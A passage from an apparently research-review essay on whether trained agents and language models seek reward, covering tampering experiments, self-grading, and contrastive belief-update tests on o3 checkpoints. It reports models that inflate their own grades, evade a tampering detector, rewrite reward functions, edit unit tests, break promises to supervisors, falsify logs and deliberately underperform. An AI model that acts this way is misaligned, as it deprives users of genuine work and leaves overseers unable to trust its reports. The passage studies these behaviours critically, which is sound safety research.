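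The agents used the tiles as predicted, although Majha and colleagues did not report how often. The agents had the map from the start, except for the location of the ordinary reward. Because maximising reward was their built-in goal, the experiment can't show what goal a network would acquire through training.

Since then, researchers have tested trained networks. In Uesato and colleagues' REALab experiments, an agent collected apples in a simulated 3D building, and the distance between two blocks encoded its feedback. Agents trained with standard RL moved the blocks enough to count as tampering in 78% of episodes. Their average return on the real task was 1.0, compared with 14.8 for an agent trained on the true rewards. The agent trained on the true rewards gained nothing from moving the blocks but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, so tampering at a low rate can happen by accident.

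Uesato and colleagues also trained a tampering detector, penalised the agent when the detector fired, and ended the episode if the detector's confidence was high. The agent learned to shift the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered in 84% of episodes. Its optimiser used the altered feedback, as in Case B, so training had rewarded the agent for finding a way around the detector. The result shows that training can teach quite elaborate tampering, but it does not show whether the agent valued a high reading.

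Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave agents an action that resets their own reward signal. The agents had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid. They also had three needs, for exploring, grasping and opening, which grew over time and which the network received as inputs. If $D_t$ is the sum of the squared needs at step $t$, the agent earned an additional reward of $D_t - D_{t+1}$ for reducing them. Over an episode of $T$ steps these rewards add up to

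$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - D_T \le D_0 = 0.75$$

The extra action set all three needs to zero. This action alone could not raise the total above 0.75, whereas reaching the goal earned up to 1 more. Metoyer checked 200 layouts at the rates of need growth used with the reset action. On every layout, a path that reached the goal with one or two resets had a discounted return of at least 1.46.

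Only 2 of 80 training runs learned the task with the reset action, while 71 of 80 did without it. In a second task, none of the 20 runs learned with the reset, compared with all 20 without it. All 80 agents in the first task also met one measure of tampering, which was pressing the reset at least once per episode. These results don't show that the agents preferred the reset to the goal, because a random policy would press it about 91 times in a 640-step episode, or on 14% of steps. The trained agents' choices were close to random, and they pressed it on between 6% and 27% of steps, depending on the settings. Metoyer concludes that the agents failed to learn the task and that their rate of pressing merely adjusted to how fast the needs grew.

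Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that a nearly random agent with a reset already collects most of the available 0.75, and that these frequent small rewards make it hard to learn from the rare reward for reaching the goal. A penalty of 0.1 per press restored learning in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 restored it in only 3 of 20. Because the penalty was part of the training reward, these results show how to prevent the failure but don't measure how much a trained agent values the reset. To measure that, researchers would have to introduce the penalty after training.

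### Language models that grade themselves

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (November 2025), David Africa and Hans Ting studied language models that set their own reward. Their formal model distinguishes the intended reward $R^*(s)$, which depends on the true state, from the implemented reward $\tilde R(o)$, which depends only on an observation. Ordinary task actions affect the observation only by changing the state, whereas a manipulating action $a_w$ can affect it directly.

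Their lemma assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that $a_w$ is available in every state and always gives an expected reward of 1, and that no task action gives more than $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ on average. An agent that always chooses $a_w$ then has the value

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

which is the highest possible. If it starts with a task action $a$ instead, it gets at most $r_{\text{task}}$ now and at most the maximum from then on, so

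$$Q^*(s, a_w) - Q^*(s, a) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \Big(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big) = 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0$$

Here $Q^*$ is the value of an action followed by the best possible choices, measured in implemented reward. Manipulation has the higher value for every discount factor below 1, however small the gap, because the lemma assumes that manipulation carries no penalty and always succeeds. Self-grading fits these assumptions well. The model writes an answer $y$ and a grade $g$ between 0 and 1, and if the grade is the reward, any answer with $g = 1$ earns the maximum.

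Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B under three conditions. In Control, the model only answered, and an external measure of quality set its reward. In Honest, the model also graded its answer, but the external measure still set the reward. In Selfgrade, the model's grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts and differed only in whether the grade determined the reward.

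The tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. The measure of summary quality was overlap with a reference text. Each run used REINFORCE for 500 rounds, cycling through 100 examples, and updated a small set of added weights.

In summarisation under Selfgrade, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Under Control, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. Under Selfgrade, inflation was about 0.92 for summarisation and 0.20 for film reviews. Under Honest, where the grade did not affect the reward, inflation was still about 0.55 for summarisation but near zero or negative for the other two tasks. Control over the reward therefore accounts for about 0.37 of the inflation in summarisation. Overconfidence could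 persist under Honest because that condition did not reward accurate grades.

These results don't show that the models wanted a high grade because, as in Case B, training makes high grades more probable whether or not the model represents reward. The procedure also doesn't require the model to see its reward.

The low accuracy is not evidence that the models chose to neglect the task either. A model could write a good summary and also give itself a 1, so it did not have to do the task badly to get a high grade. Under Selfgrade, the reward depended only on the grade, so training did not reward better answers. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the inflated grade as separate sources of reward, but Mistral could also have kept a skill that training did not change.

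Researchers could learn more by freezing the weights after Selfgrade training and changing how the model's score depends on its output. For example, they could tell the model that low grades now score highest, or that its score comes from a number in a separate file. A model with a habit of writing high grades would keep writing them, while one that pursued its score would write a 0 in the first case and edit the file in the second, provided it believed what it was told.

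Africa and Ting also caution that separating the grade from the reward might not be enough for more capable models. Such a model might inflate its grades to win trust, or to influence its deployment or future training data. The version with a second round is meant to detect this instrumental motive. The motive is harder to exclude for a language model, which may believe its scores have consequences even when they have none.

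### Tampering that training did not directly reward

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) report a result that the Case B explanation doesn't fully cover. They trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, and some of the models then rewrote their own reward function in an environment they had not trained on (summarised in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, 2026). Training had never directly reinforced that action, so the models must have generalised from simpler kinds of gaming.

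The models tampered with their reward in fewer than 1% of trials. Retraining them not to game the simpler tasks did not eliminate the tampering, and neither did training them to be harmless. According to the review, the result is important, but such a training series may not arise naturally. The low rate also makes it hard to tell whether the models learned to pursue reward or to exploit any weakness in a task. If a model tampered in 0.1% of trials, and removing the downsides of tampering doubled that rate, researchers would need about 23,500 trials in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

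Later tests have found larger effects without any special training. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted a set of classic grid worlds into text. In one of them, a bucket of water makes all the tomatoes look watered. The observed reward counts the tomatoes that look watered, while a hidden reward counts the ones that are.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
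|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |

The gaps suggest that three of the four models used the bucket, but the prompts described only the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions. They didn't state the goal or what earned reward, so the models may not have known that the bucket was a way to cheat. In another grid world, Qwen3-235B-Thinking walked onto a tile that could shut it down because it mistook the tile for an item to collect. This earned it a high safety score by accident, and a model could end up at the bucket through a similar mistake.

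Çağatan and Zhao did test the effect of stating the goal in the prompt for a boat-race task, where an agent can collect reward by moving back and forth instead of completing laps. When the prompt told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still well below the maximum of about 45. Running the same comparison on the tomato-watering task would show how much of the gap comes from confusion about the task. If the prompt also explained what the bucket does, and using it took time away from watering, the test would resemble the choice between readings and payments.

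*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a test in a more familiar setting, where a model can reach its sales quota by logging an invalid sale, which alters the record that measures its success. A model might do this to get a high figure or because it interpreted the task as reaching the quota. To tell which, researchers would also need a version whose prompt makes clear that only valid sales matter.

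All such tests assume that the model takes stated penalties into account, but small models may not. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) let models either answer a question themselves or lose points to ask for help. Three of them, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, kept asking even when doing so was certain to lower their score. When the prompt stated the accuracy and penalty of each option, models chose the one with the higher expected score in only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials. In one version, the prompt directly stated the expected score for asking for help, and introducing a small penalty made all seven models ask more often. If a model like these gave up points on its task to raise the number on a display, it might only be ignoring the penalty. Researchers should therefore first offer it options that lose points and have nothing to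 do with the display, and check that it declines them.

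## Testing language models that see or infer how they are scored

A bandit network sees its reward after every pull and uses it to learn about its task, but language models usually don't see theirs. During RL training, the model reads a prompt, perhaps runs some code, and writes an answer. A grader, which may be a program or another model, then scores the answer and sends the score only to the optimiser, so the reward never appears in the model's context, the text it works from.

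The model can still have beliefs about its grader. It may find unit tests in its working folder, and before RL begins it has been trained on a great deal of text about how companies train and test models like it. Let $c$ be the context, $g(y)$ the score the grader would give an answer $y$, and $u(y)$ how well that answer does what the user or developer wants. One model might choose answers with high $\mathbb{E}[g(y) \mid c]$, while another might choose answers with high $\mathbb{E}[u(y) \mid c]$. When the grader rewards what people want, the two models behave alike, just as signal-pursuing and task-inferring agents do with an accurate display. A model might also do neither, and *Physics of RL* gives the extreme case of one that has memorised a table of good actions for every training environment and has no concept of reward.

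Language models have a big advantage for these experiments because researchers can tell them that the score no longer measures how well they do the task, though it is difficult to get the models to believe this.

### Scores in the context

A language model with its scores in the context can observe its reward while its weights stay fixed. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) had models attempt the same problem many times. Each new prompt contained the earlier attempts, their scores labeled "Reward", and an instruction either to try something different from all the earlier attempts or to write the best answer it could based on the highest-scoring ones. In one task, GPT-4.1 had to combine four numbers using arithmetic to reach 24.

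The answers improved as the record of attempts grew, and performance dropped when the researchers removed the rewards or shortened the record. Song and colleagues trace this kind of learning to the 2016 networks of Wang and Duan. The experiment does not establish Song and colleagues' conclusion that the model maximises the reward signal as it works. The prompt told the model to build on its highest-scoring attempts, so following instructions would have led it to pursue high scores. A high score was also evidence of a good answer, so a model whose only goal was to solve the puzzle would have used the scores in the same way. The dependence on reward may also not hold generally, given Kwon and colleagues' results with false or missing rewards.

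The arithmetic puzzle would make a better test, because the model can check its own answers. Suppose the four numbers are 1, 1, 4 and 6, and the context shows a score of 0 for $1 \times 1 \times 4 \times 6 = 24$ and a score of 1 for $1 + 1 + 4 + 6 = 12$. The experimenter tells the model that the scoring program is faulty and doesn't ask for high scores. A signal-pursuing model would then give an expression that equals 12, while a task-inferring model would give one that equals 24. Without the warning about the scoring program, a task-inferring model might reasonably conclude that the real task was to reach 12.

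The model still improved when it supplied its own scores in the puzzle and in a creative writing task. Its weights were fixed, so nothing reinforced inflated scores, unlike in Africa and Ting's Selfgrade training.

Researchers have also begun to train language models for this kind of adaptation, as Duan and colleagues did with small networks. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trains a model across several episodes of a task. The model reflects on feedback from earlier episodes and changes its approach while its weights stay fixed. It outperformed ordinary RL by 11% on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14% on MineSweeper and 19% on a simulated shopping site. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also puts past episodes and reflections into the context, but trains the model to maximize only the reward from the final episode.

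Training an agent on its final score can favour different behaviour from training it on its total score. Suppose an agent plays three episodes and sees its score after each. If it repeats a safe strategy, it scores 0.6 every time, for a total of 1.8. If it explores, it scores 0.2, 0.2 and then 1.0, for a total of 1.4. Training on the final episode favours exploring, so it penalises an agent for pursuing the highest total of observed scores. It doesn't penalise pursuing a high final score, so better results on these games are still consistent with both an agent that pursues the score and one that uses it to infer the task.

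### A hint about which answer earns reward

Most of the evidence about models that have to infer their reward comes from a single training run. OpenAI saved copies, called checkpoints, of its reasoning model o3 during RL that aimed to make it more capable, before any safety training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, examines how the model's written reasoning changed during this training. "Metagaming" is their term for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. For example, a model asked to file a safety report might speculate about which keywords a scoring program will look for.

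Metagaming became more common in tests of both capability and alignment. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model explicitly wrote that it was probably in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training included no alignment tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because metagaming also rose in a test where reasoning length stayed about the same.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tests the conflict with a simple task. The user asks for a number, and a stray field in the prompt hints that an odd number will earn reward, contrary to the user's instruction. The gaming rate is how often the model gives an odd number. The late checkpoint consistently had a higher gaming rate than both the early checkpoint and OpenAI's released o3 across several wordings of the instruction.

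As training went on, the model increasingly followed the hint when the field was renamed from "reward" to "score" or "grade", but not when it was renamed "cost", "loss" or "evaluation". So the model was not just following any conspicuous hint. People usually want costs and losses to be low, which suggests that the model responded to the meaning of the word. "Evaluation" fits this explanation less well, since a high evaluation is usually good.

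The late checkpoint also worked hard to follow the hint. When the researchers wrote it in Brainfuck, a programming language that is hard to read, the model decoded it by reasoning alone. It sometimes gave an odd number even when the prompt said that this would be misaligned and unwanted, or that a person would read its reasoning if it disobeyed the user. In one case, it reasoned that the dataset was too large for anyone to review and that the warning was only meant to scare it.

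These warnings are useful because they address the most natural innocent explanation, which is that a model trying to do what people want could take the field as evidence of the real task, much as a bandit network takes a 1 on the display as evidence of a payment. Telling the model that nobody wants an odd number should remove that evidence, but only if the model believes the warning, and its reasoning often went through every plausible reading of the prompt several times. Another warning gave the percentage of responses that "must be checked for compliance with user instructions", and the model sometimes disobeyed even when a check was almost certain. This doesn't show that it didn't care about losing reward, because nothing in the warning linked a failed check to a lower reward.

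The lower gaming rate in the released o3 probably comes from safety training, which may have made the model care less about reward or made it better at recognising tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also report mixed changes between the late checkpoint and the released model. In a test where the model could falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where high scores would prevent the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and deliberate underperformance from 1.7% to 10.8%. They couldn't yet tell whether the improvement in the log test came from better motives or from reasoning that the model no longer wrote down.

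Among setups for agents that observe their reward, the toy environment is most like a bandit task with a note stating which arm the display favours. The model is given a description of the reward but never receives a reward reading, so the environment tests only how it responds to the description. The late checkpoint repeatedly acted on a reward it would never see, which counts against Mikulik's claim that an agent needs direct access to reward to pursue it. But the checkpoint had learned the word "reward" from its training text, whereas a small bandit network receives reward only as a number.

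### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a more controlled test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure it, they change those beliefs and check whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

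The researchers changed the model's beliefs by training it on synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, written as though some claim were true. For example, the documents might describe an OpenAI grader that gives higher scores to Python code with list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list) than to code with loops. The documents describe only what the grader rewards and never show a model acting on it, so the trained model can't simply copy the behaviour.

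A single belief was not enough. A model that cares only about its users might infer that users like comprehensions too, and start writing them for that reason. In early experiments, the researchers saw this with a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. It read that EU law preferred comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted them. They therefore made the documents describe a conflict in which the grader wants comprehensions and another party wants loops. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. Let $G$ be the grader, $D$ the other party, $f$ a feature of the answer and $\neg f$ its opposite. The grader gap is

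$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is the share of answers that have the feature $f$. A model that always does what the grader wants has a gap of 1, one that always sides with the other party has a gap of −1, and one with a fixed style has a gap of 0.

Rates near 0 or 1 have little room to move, so Højmark and colleagues mostly report the gap in log-odds:

$$\Delta_f = \log \frac{R(G_f, D_{\neg f})}{1 - R(G_f, D_{\neg f})} - \log \frac{R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)}{1 - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)}$$

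They smooth each rate slightly so that neither term becomes infinite.

The researchers applied the test to four checkpoints from the o3 run. The features were coding choices that don't affect whether the code is correct: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of the three features, six pairs of parties and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

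Averaged over these tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three parties grew from the early to the late checkpoint. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little or not at all, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The increase was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less certain on longer agentic exercises.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model needs a restricted tool to finish a coding task, and it can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while the other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise. The gaps in the last two columns are calculated from these rates without smoothing.

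| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

In the early checkpoint, believing that the grader rewards finishing rather than honesty roughly doubled the odds that the model would break a promise. In the late checkpoint, that belief multiplied the odds by almost 70. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewards finishing, close to its rate before it read any documents, so the larger change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model could falsify a report to regulators.

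The model's reasoning suggests that the conflict between the two parties was not always as sharp as the researchers intended. In four of the coding task sets, the checkpoints often recalled the grader's preference but almost never mentioned the other party's. A model that remembers only that graders like single quotation marks isn't choosing between the grader and the leadership, and it might again infer that everyone likes them. Højmark and colleagues considered several other explanations for the rise, including better recall in later checkpoints, and concluded that none adequately explains it. The honesty experiment is harder to explain by forgetting, because in at least one transcript the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership objects to broken promises, predicted that the grader would fail an honest answer, and then broke its promise.

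### Checking the measure on known models

To check that the grader gap measures what it should, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the test correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 percentage points against users when the feature was comprehensions. But on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its new preference least reliably.

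They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained by RL on coding tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the unit tests. In gpt-oss-120b, the average gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the version that cheated. In Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b developed the stronger tendency to cheat. The documents also described an OpenAI grader, which may have less effect on a model from another company.

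The documents never mentioned editing tests, and quotation marks and loops are unrelated to it, so a narrow habit of editing tests would not explain the larger gap. Training that rewarded cheating seems to have made the models respond more to what graders want in general. But the cheating models provide a weaker check than the three models with a known target, because nobody knows independently what the cheating models value.

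### Documents and prompts

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would take much less work, but Højmark and colleagues had two reasons not to. The beliefs are false and often implausible, such as a rule from OpenAI's leadership about loops, so a model that read them in a prompt would probably doubt them. A capable model might also recognise the conflict as a test and do what it thought the tester wanted.

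The researchers tried the prompt version anyway, and it worked when they told the model which party to please. Without that instruction, both the early and the late checkpoint leaned towards the grader, but the method didn't consistently show which leaned more. When the conflict was in the user's message, the gap between grader and users was 56 points for the early checkpoint and 69 for the late one, while the gap between grader and leadership was 50 and 48. When the conflict was in the system or developer message, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. The newer model gpt-5.5 favoured the grader by 19 and 40 points when the conflict was in the user's message. Those gaps changed to −9 and −5 after the researchers added a one-line label encouraging it to think about what the task was testing.

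The researchers conclude that metagaming distorts the prompt version. In a few transcripts, the model raises the possibility that the stated preference is a trap and then chooses against the grader. However, the researchers judge the prompt version partly on its failure to show the rise they expected, and they acknowledge that its results would look much the same if reward-seeking had not grown. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps for an unrelated reason. The best independent support for the document method is that it detected the change in Redwood's models, which the researchers had not trained.

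Documents can also have unintended effects. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, by the same team, describes an attempt to teach Kimi K2.5 that high scores on a test would lead its developers to remove its abilities. The model sometimes concluded that its developers had already removed them, and did badly because it believed it was no longer clever enough. The team also notes that models could often state the new facts when asked but didn't think of them while working. A gap near zero could therefore mean that a model doesn't seek reward, or that it didn't recall the documents during the task.

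### Whether reward is the goal

The grader gap measures how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues state that their definition doesn't distinguish terminal from instrumental reward-seeking. In *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, the team suspects that current models mostly want to please the grader without ulterior motives, but says all of its results fit both explanations.

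The team proposes to separate instrumental from terminal reward-seekers by instead changing whether the model believes that graders can affect its long-term goals. An instrumental reward-seeker should stop deferring to a grader that can't affect those goals, while a terminal one should keep deferring. This is the same idea as comparing a bandit whose readings unlock a second round with one whose readings lead to nothing. The documents would need to make clear that the powerless grader still scores every answer, because a terminal reward-seeker would also stop deferring if it thought that scoring had stopped.

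Some researchers think the toy environment already provides evidence about what kind of reward-seeker a model is. In the discussion of that post, one participant argued that a model with a hidden long-term goal would be unwise to take such obvious bait, because doing so reveals its misalignment. A model that takes the bait therefore probably cares only about the reward for the current episode. A researcher who had studied the o3 checkpoints disagreed, arguing that safety training had not yet begun, so the model had little reason to learn that looking misaligned would have bad consequences for it. The model might also have correctly expected that no one would retrain it heavily over a toy task. The researcher's conclusion about the type of reward-seeker was "we can't tell what it is".

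Turner argued in 2022 that trained agents do not optimise reward, and has since replied to people who think reward hacking refutes this. Turner says the term "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to earn a high score, such as writing the expected test results into its code. In reward optimisation, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function. Turner says almost all reported cases are specification gaming, citing experiments by Denison and colleagues in which models modified their reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

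Turner adds that a model's written reasoning can't establish whether it values reward itself. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AI, seeking reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward itself.

Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022, because language models know about reward before RL begins and training can strengthen thoughts about it. Turner still predicts that it won't emerge from standard RL by itself. To count as a counterexample, a model would have to meet the 2022 definition of a reward optimizer, choosing reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal, without having learned this from instructions or demonstrations.

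None of the o3 results meets that standard. The model that broke its promise did so to complete its task and didn't tamper with the grader. The toy environment comes closer, because a model that gives an odd number gets the hinted reward and fails the user's request, but this is one tiny task and the model doesn't interfere with any signal. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, some checkpoints that could run commands searched for or opened grading scripts in roughly a quarter to a third of samples. Reading a grading script gives a model information about its reward, but it isn't reward tampering.

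However, the grader gap is evidence against the idea that these models only exploit weaknesses in their tasks. The model's choice of quotation marks followed its beliefs about the grader, even though single quotation marks don't make any unit test easier to pass. The gap is evidence that the model chose actions because they earn reward, which Turner counts as reward optimisation even without tampering. But a learned rule of doing whatever the grader is said to like would produce the same gap, so this result doesn't show whether reward is the model's main goal, or a goal at all.

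Evidence from inside a model could help here. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers found an internal representation of the grader. Suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This shows that the model used the representation, but suppression would have the same effect on a model that used its idea of the grader to work out what the task required.

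The contrastive design could also be used on language agents that observe their scores. Suppose an agent plays a game repeatedly and sees a score after each attempt. One copy learns from documents that the score is faulty and rises whenever the agent takes the blue door, while users want it to take the red one. A second copy learns the reverse, and each copy sees scores that match its documents. The gap is how often the first copy takes the blue door minus how often the second does. Here the faulty score takes the place of the grader, so a signal-pursuing agent would have a gap near 1 and a task-inferring agent a gap near −1. An agent that always preferred one door would have a gap of 0, as would one that had forgotten the documents and didn't respond to its scores. An agent that had forgotten the documents but trusted its scores would look signal-pursuing, so the researchers would have to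 check that it remembered the fault while playing.
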